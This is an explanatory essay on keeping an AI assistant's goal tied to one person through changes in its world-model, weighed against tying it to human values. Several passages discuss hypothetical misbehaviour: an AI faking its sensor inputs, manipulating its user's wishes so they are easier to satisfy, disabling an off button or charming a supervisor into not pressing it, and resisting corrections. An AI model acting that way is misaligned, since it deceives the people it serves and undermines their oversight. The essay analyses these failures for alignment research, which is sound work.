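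*Constituting What Counts* suggests making translation permanent, so that the AI doesn't have to learn a single correct ontology. People decide which lasting things exist, and the AI works out the events and processes that involve them. People would then control Ada's entry, and the AI would fill in what happens to her. If she had a stroke or was copied, people would decide whether the entry still applied. They seem the right ones to decide this, but someone still has to connect the entry to the AI's model each time the model changes.

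### Fixing the goal to sensor readings

An AI with a goal about sensor readings doesn't need to repeat the search, for the same reason that AIXI avoids ontological crises. One of Armstrong's readers recommended defining rewards only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, and keeping those terms the same in every later model. This is already common in reinforcement learning, where the reward signal is itself an input.

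However, a goal defined by sensor readings is about the signal, so an AI can satisfy it by playing a recording of Ada into its own microphone. Arbital proposes a test in which researchers give an AI the ability to fool its own senses, teach it a goal, and check whether it pursues the real object even when it could fake the signal. A goal defined this way also depends on the hardware, so when Ada buys a new camera, someone has to decide which of its readings replace the old ones.

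Sensor readings are more useful for stopping the assistant. A physical stop button works whether or not the assistant can find Ada in its model. A burglar could press it too, but stopping a household assistant by mistake usually does little harm. Arbital makes a similar suggestion about distant superintelligences, which may influence what an AI believes but can't press a switch in front of it. The button can stop the assistant from serving the wrong person, but the assistant still needs another way to identify the right one.

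### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Refinement | Replacement | Ada is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask after the change | Works if the AI notices the ambiguity | Fails if the AI can't find anyone to ask | Developers can answer, but may not know what she would want |
| Ask before the change | Works if Ada understands the question | Can work while the old version still runs | Only her earlier answers are available |
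| Act cautiously when the goal splinters | Limits harm from the ambiguities it detects | May leave no usable goal to be cautious with | May withhold help that she needs |
| Trace the cause of the data or code | Leaves several links to choose from | Might work if the new model represents agents and causes | Still refers to her, but her present wishes may be unknown |
| Rerun a search program | Works while her structure stays recognisable | Fails if the program can't read the new model | May pick a recording or a lookalike |
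| Inspect the model again | Works if people can keep up | Works only if people can understand the new model | People must decide who speaks for her |
| Fix the goal to sensor readings | Terms stay the same | Terms stay the same | A recording can satisfy the goal |

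## Is it easier to keep a goal tied to one person than to human values?

Every remedy for a lost reference to Ada takes effort, so developers might consider making an AI care directly about what people value, such as health, freedom and honesty, instead of tying its goal to her. Supporters of deference think a person is the easier target, but that depends largely on what the AI has to identify. To identify Ada's body, it must know which woman in the house she is and where she went yesterday. Identifying her as someone with wishes that an assistant can follow or override is a different task.

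A parcel service only has to identify a woman physically, because it succeeds if the parcel reaches her. An assistant that books an operation for her also has to know whether she agreed, and whether she did so of her own accord or because the assistant talked her into it.

### Why one person looks like the smaller target

An AI's goal can be much simpler than human goals if the AI learns the details later. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, calls such a goal a *compressed pointer*. For example, an AI can have the abstract goal of cooperating with humans while knowing very little about them.

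A rough calculation shows why a short goal tied to one person is attractive. Suppose each clause of a goal has a 99% chance of keeping its meaning through a change of model, independently of the others. A goal with 10 clauses has about a 90% chance of keeping them all, but a goal with 1,000 clauses has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance. But a long goal that loses 10 clauses still has 990, while an AI whose short goal loses the clause identifying Ada may serve somebody else entirely.

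A compressed pointer can also refer to human values, though. "Whatever humans value" is a short description, and an AI could learn what it covers in the same way. A pointer to Ada therefore has this advantage over a written list of values, but not over a pointer to human values.

Deference itself may also be simple. Yudkowsky has suggested that corrigibility could have a compact core, though nobody has written one down yet. This core would be the same if aliens were building the AI, whereas human values are full of details particular to humans. Wentworth expects corrigibility to be mathematically simple if it works out at all, which would make it easier for researchers to check whether they had found the right concept inside a network. He also gives an argument from a conversation with Yudkowsky that people value being able to correct their AI, so a complete encoding of human values has to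 include corrigibility. If that is right, encoding deference can't be harder than encoding human values completely.

Another argument is that deference tolerates mistakes. If the assistant is wrong about how Ada likes her coffee, she can correct it. Developers would then only need to reach a *basin of corrigibility*, a range of goals good enough that an AI with any of them would help correct its own remaining flaws. Demski warns that an AI doesn't get this property just from serving what a person wants at each moment. Deference also doesn't fix a mistake about who Ada is, because the assistant would then accept corrections from someone else, which makes things worse.

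Max Harms, who co-wrote the proposal to make corrigibility an AI's single objective, takes deference furthest. In an interview with Wilbin, he proposed training AI with deference to human control as its only goal, without even the goals of being harmless or moral. Developers would reward a model for being willing to shut itself down or give up power. If deference were instead a constraint on other goals, Harms says, an AI might have reasons to get around it.

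A single goal avoids that conflict but removes a safeguard. If a thief takes Ada's place in the goal and asks the assistant to empty her bank account, an assistant that only defers would do it, while one that also valued honesty might still refuse.

### How much of the case is about her body?

Most of these arguments are strongest for finding Ada's body, where engineers can check the assistant's answer by looking. "What Ada wants" is an equally short phrase, but as with "next week's winning lottery number", a short description doesn't make the answer easy to find.

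The hope for a simple core of corrigibility does concern Ada's wishes, but following an order well means following it as she intended. If she asks for a quiet afternoon, she doesn't want the assistant to lock her grandchildren out. An AI that could work out all such unstated conditions would already know a good deal about what people value, so building it to defer to her would save its designers less work than it seemed.

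Training on human writing helps keep a goal tied to one person, but it also helps keep a goal tied to human values. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AIs have to understand concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Helpfulness is close to deferring to one person, while harmlessness and honesty are values.

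### Wanting things that may not exist

Wentworth's pointers problem arises even if the AI knows exactly where Ada is. What she wants depends on latent variables in her own model of the world, and those variables may not correspond to anything real. According to *The Pointers Problem*, the AI may predict badly if it uses her model, but a better model may not define the things she cares about.

Her behaviour reveals only part of what she wants. She may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, although she will never find out and nothing she does could affect it. Her choices therefore can't show how much she cares. Even the choices she does make are ambiguous, as Armstrong showed in a result that Demski discusses. Someone who always picks the best option by a standard $U$ behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option by the opposite standard:

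$$\arg\max_a U(a) = \arg\min_a \big(-U(a)\big)$$

So an Ada who likes tea and chooses well acts just like an Ada who hates tea and always chooses badly. A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second version. People rule it out because they already assume a lot about one another.

Demski imagines people who try to please the ghosts of their ancestors and who explain honesty, diligence and family loyalty in those terms. An AI that knows there are no ghosts has nothing to do for the ghosts themselves, but it is harder to tell what should happen to the values they were used to explain. If these people learned that ghosts don't exist, they could keep all those values without the explanation, drop them all, or keep only those they would have come to anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, in which case an AI that simply predicted it would not be giving them what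 they wanted.

One reader replied that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts and would still guide them. This is probably true of Ada if she only lights a candle for her late mother. But the problem also affects concepts that people rely on every day. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition, although many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. If Ada asks for help with her depression, an assistant whose model contains only the separate problems has no single thing to reduce, and it would be making a bad mistake if it settled for convincing her that she is cured.

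Demski suggests that the AI should use whichever model best tracks the things the person it serves cares about, by that person's own standards. That person might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is better than she can, and could trust an AI for the same reason.

All of this applies equally to human values, Wentworth's main subject. But an AI that serves only Ada has one person's concepts to interpret, while an AI that serves everyone has to interpret the concepts of billions of people who disagree about what exists, including whether there are ghosts.

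### Wishes that the assistant can change

An AI that understood Ada's wishes perfectly could still change them to make them easier to satisfy. Demski calls this the hard problem of *wireheading*, a word that usually refers to an AI taking control of its own reward signal. Here, the AI would instead manipulate the person whose wishes define its goal.

Suppose Ada wants to stay in her house, which she rates at 10, and not to move to a flat, which she rates at 2. The assistant can help her stay, with a 60% chance of success, and if it fails she has to move. Or it can persuade her to move, after which she would rate the flat at 9 and the house at 3. What it should do depends on whose ratings count:

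| Ratings that count | Help her stay | Persuade her to move |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's after the assistant acts | 6.8 | 9 |
| Ada's before the assistant acts | 6.8 | 2 |
| An average over her possible later selves | 6.7 | 2.7 |

If the assistant's goal is to satisfy whatever Ada wants after it acts, it has an incentive to persuade her to want something different. Demski considers using her present wishes instead, which removes this incentive. But the goal then changes whenever she changes her mind, so the assistant's plans may be inconsistent over time. Designers could fix the goal to her wishes on the day they switch the assistant on, but it might then resist her if she later changed her mind for good reasons.

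The last row follows an idea from the Alignment Research Center, as summarized by a commenter on another post. The AI considers all the actions it could take and what Ada's later selves would think of each result. The figures assume that persuaded Adas get a tenth of the weight. Since most of her later selves still love the house, persuading one of them achieves little. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a group of later selves is even more complicated to refer to than Ada.

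Armstrong proposed another solution, in which the AI plans as if it couldn't manipulate the person. Demski calls it the best idea so far but points out that it could produce odd plans. An AI that ignored its influence on Ada, but not on her equally impressionable sister, would expect them to react differently to the same words. Someone also has to specify which influences count as manipulation.

### Byrnes's objection: the simple concepts depend on free will

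Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argued in the 11 May 2026 post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that there may be no such specification. Byrnes thinks notions like empowerment and corrigibility are simple only in an intuitive picture of people that an accurate model would drop.

The picture comes from how people understand one another's behaviour. We can't predict exactly how someone will reach for a cup, but we can predict that the coffee will end up in their mouth. So we imagine an inner force that wants the coffee, and treat the wanting as if it had no cause of its own. When we notice a cause, the person seems less free. People who learn that a hormone from an empty stomach is making them want lunch may feel a little like puppets.

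Within this picture, what an assistant should respect is easy to define. Ada is empowered if she gets what she wants of her own free will. She is manipulated if the causes of her action lead back to someone else's free will. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, Bob really acted. An AI that doesn't want its supervisor to switch it off could disable the off button or charm the supervisor into not pressing it, and both seem wrong because they override the supervisor's free will.

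In an accurate model, Ada's wishes have causes in her body, her past and her surroundings, which include the assistant. Suppose the assistant has to tell her that there is a rail strike and that the weather will be lovely. It predicts that she will cancel her trip 80% of the time if she hears about the strike first, but only 30% of the time if she hears about the weather first. It must choose an order, knowing the likely effect. The question "Was it her decision or mine?" had an answer when the assistant modeled her will as uncaused, but in the accurate model both of them are among the causes of everything she decides. This is an ontological crisis, even though the assistant knows exactly which body is Ada's.

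Byrnes was looking for a firm definition because of a design in which an AI wants people to feel good and also wants to respect their preferences and norms. The first motive might override the second. The AI could gradually shift people's norms until they accepted a future of drugged bliss, and it could regard each step as good advice. People similarly call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

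Byrnes considers many alternative definitions and finds none that helps. An AI with no preference about what people end up wanting couldn't explain difficult ideas well, because that requires caring whether the listener understands, and what people understand affects what they want. An AI that avoided having large effects would have to withhold some good advice, which can change a life as much as brainwashing can. An AI could also compare its influence with what Ada would conclude after unlimited reflection, but it isn't clear that such reflection has a single result, and an AI that followed the result might refuse to let the present Ada correct it.

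Humans can be helpful while believing in free will, so perhaps an AI could too. Byrnes compares this belief to the impression that the moon follows us as we walk at night, which wouldn't stop anyone from working at NASA. But engineers who plan a flight to the moon ignore that impression and use physics. An AI that planned with an accurate model of Ada would likewise ignore its intuitive picture of her, which contains its concept of manipulation.

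### What the replies rescue

Harms also has no formal way to tell counsel from manipulation, and proposed a stopgap rule that penalizes the AI for changing a person's values at all, compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes had objected that even true facts change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that the rule protects only *terminal* values, the things someone wants for their own sake. The AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that the objection might be overstated, but still had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into a brain-like AI.

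Harms's rule works well for facts about shops and trains, but less well for facts about ghosts. Learning that there are no ghosts could change what people want for its own sake if they had based their morality on ghosts. Demski also argues against separating values sharply from beliefs.

Jacob Cannell also replied to Byrnes's criticism. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argued that much of what people value, including fun, comes from pursuing empowerment, roughly the ability to control one's future. Byrnes had understood Cannell to expect that an AI would learn from its own case what it means not to be manipulated, and then apply this to humans. Cannell answered that this wasn't quite the idea, and that an AI that sought only its own empowerment would be a dangerous sociopath. Cannell agreed that human desires can be manipulated and that an AI might find that manipulating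 people is the best way to increase their long-term potential, but thought that parents and every approach to alignment face the same trade-off.

An assistant can manipulate someone without reducing her empowerment, at least by one common measure, which counts, in bits, how many different futures her actions can reliably bring about. If Ada can choose between eight futures, she has 3 bits. If the assistant persuades her always to choose the one it prefers, she still has 3 bits, because she could still reach the other seven. The calculation also requires someone to specify which part of the world is Ada and which of its movements are her actions, and a model that contains only fields specifies neither.

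Other readers thought that Byrnes was giving up too much. One described deception without mentioning free will. The AI says something false or misleading, Ada comes to believe something untrue, and she acts on it in a way that serves the AI's preferences instead of her own. This seems right, and it would still apply in an accurate model, because beliefs can be false whatever caused them. It would forbid an assistant to lie to Ada about her options, but it wouldn't help the assistant choose between two honest ways of telling her about the strike and the weather.

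Another reader thought Ada could set the limit herself by telling the assistant not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to warn her about doubtful cases. A sceptic replied that an AI with any other aim would look for forms of influence she wouldn't object to at the time, and might also keep her from asking awkward questions. The proposer answered that an AI whose main aim was to follow her instructions would have no motive to do this. So the remedy works best for an AI that is already deferential, and Harms's single goal would help make an AI deferential.

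One argument for a natural concept of non-manipulation is that minds solve large problems by breaking them into smaller ones, and whatever is working on one part must not take over the rest. For example, a plan to dry a sweater in ten minutes shouldn't cancel the wider plan to look nice tonight. So any general intelligence may need something like corrigibility between its own parts. Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. Even if the argument is correct, it shows only that a solution exists, not what it is.

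### Agency and temperature

The best defense of these concepts may be that useful concepts can depend on limited knowledge. An observer who could follow every particle in a gas would not need temperature, but temperature is still a coherent concept and thermometers still work. Agency might likewise be a coherent concept, even if an observer who knew enough would not need it.

Demski's *Vingean agency*, which builds on earlier work by Yudkowsky, defines something as an agent, from an observer's point of view, if the observer can predict its results better than its actions. Suppose Ada walks to the station by any of 8 equally likely routes and arrives in time for her train on 95% of mornings. The assistant has 3 bits of uncertainty about her route but only about 0.3 bits about whether she will catch the train, so she looks like an agent who wants to catch it. If the assistant learned to predict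 every turn she takes, that gap would disappear, and she would no longer be an agent from its point of view.

That would be a serious weakness if a household assistant could know so much about her, but its knowledge and computing power will always be limited, so it will probably always have a use for the concept. Temperature does have one advantage, which is that someone who knows how every particle is moving can still calculate it. An assistant that could predict Ada perfectly would have no uncertainty left from which to calculate her agency, so it would have to remember or imagine knowing less.

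Byrnes accepts that Vingean agency might be a rigorous concept, but denies that it separates counsel from manipulation. We can use the definition to identify someone who has wishes, but not to tell whether those wishes are her own. If an AI brainwashes someone into wanting paperclips, and the victim then makes them by clever and surprising means, the victim is still a Vingean agent. Likewise, if the assistant made Ada want a different train, she could still take any of 8 routes to catch it, and the numbers would be the same.

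A commenter who had developed the idea further suggested asking whether Ada would trust the change. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should normally defer to their own future opinions:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = x\big) = x$$

If Ada knows she will be 70% sure of something next week after reading about it, she should be 70% sure of it now. But she shouldn't adopt in advance the opinions she will form while drunk. The commenter calls a change *legitimate* if it passes a test of this kind. Many people would refuse heroin even though they know they would want more of it afterwards, because they don't regard that change in what they want as legitimate.

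This guides an assistant better than a bare ban on manipulation, since Ada can say in advance which influences she would trust. But the commenter expects the full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. If so, an assistant that had to respect Ada's real wishes could not avoid that complexity by deferring to her.

### Serving someone whose concepts don't fit

Even an assistant that understood Ada and never manipulated her might have options that she could not understand. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), expects this from an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't conceive of, so Conitzer tells a story, in seven short memoirs, about humans who serve ants.

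In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when the colonies begin to die. In the second, they have more freedom but get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them next to the ants. Tighter rules prevent this but also block some useful help. If humans may only give the ants information, they can't explain an infection to them. If they may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can lead an infected ant away but can't use an antifungal.

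In the last two memoirs, the humans have almost complete freedom. In one, they treat the ant hill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, so the ants can never leave Earth. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants off at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

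For a household assistant, the gap is far smaller. Ada may not follow the chemistry of a new drug, but she can understand that it will probably relieve her pain and may make her sleepy. Conitzer considers whether people, given enough effort and help, could always contribute usefully to an AI's decisions, but sees no reason to be confident that they could. The memoirs are stronger as a warning about AI vastly more capable than any household needs.

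They also barely change the comparison between targets. Humans who tried to serve ant values in general would face the same difficulty as humans who served one ant. A possible exception is if there are objective facts about right and wrong. Conitzer suggests that a superintelligent AI might then discover them itself, and people could feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. That would favour a goal about what is good over a goal about Ada, though she might not like what the AI discovered.

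### Which arguments favour one target?

Ghosts, ambiguous choices and limited concepts cause trouble for both targets, so they can't settle which is easier. Byrnes's argument counts more against a goal tied to one person. An AI with a fixed goal, such as preserving forests, can't make forests healthier by changing what people want, so it has no reason to redefine success by persuading them, though it might still manipulate people who got in its way. A full account of human values would also need the concept of manipulation, since most people value not being manipulated. But a deferential AI depends on that concept more. If it is vague, the AI has no clear way to determine whether it is deferring, whereas for an AI that serves human values it is only one vague item among many.

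A goal about Ada does have advantages over one about human values. Its designers don't have to decide whose values count. The chimpanzee case shows that this decision can be a moral choice even when it doesn't look like one. The designers can also check whether the assistant has identified the right woman, and she can object when it gets her wishes wrong.

Human values are a safer target in one respect, because they are spread over many people. An AI that learned from a million people and misidentified one of them would behave almost the same, but an assistant that misidentifies Ada fails to serve the only person it was meant to serve. Ada's death would also leave the assistant with nobody to serve, while an AI with a goal about human values could still pursue it.

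It is probably easier to tie a goal to one person than to human values if the task is to keep track of a body. There is much less reason to think that a person's wishes are easier to track than human values in general, except that there are fewer of them. Designers could hedge by giving the assistant a few values of its own, such as honesty and a reluctance to harm anyone. These could restrain it if it lost track of Ada or mistook a thief for her, but they could also give it reasons to resist her corrections, which is the conflict that Harms wants to avoid.
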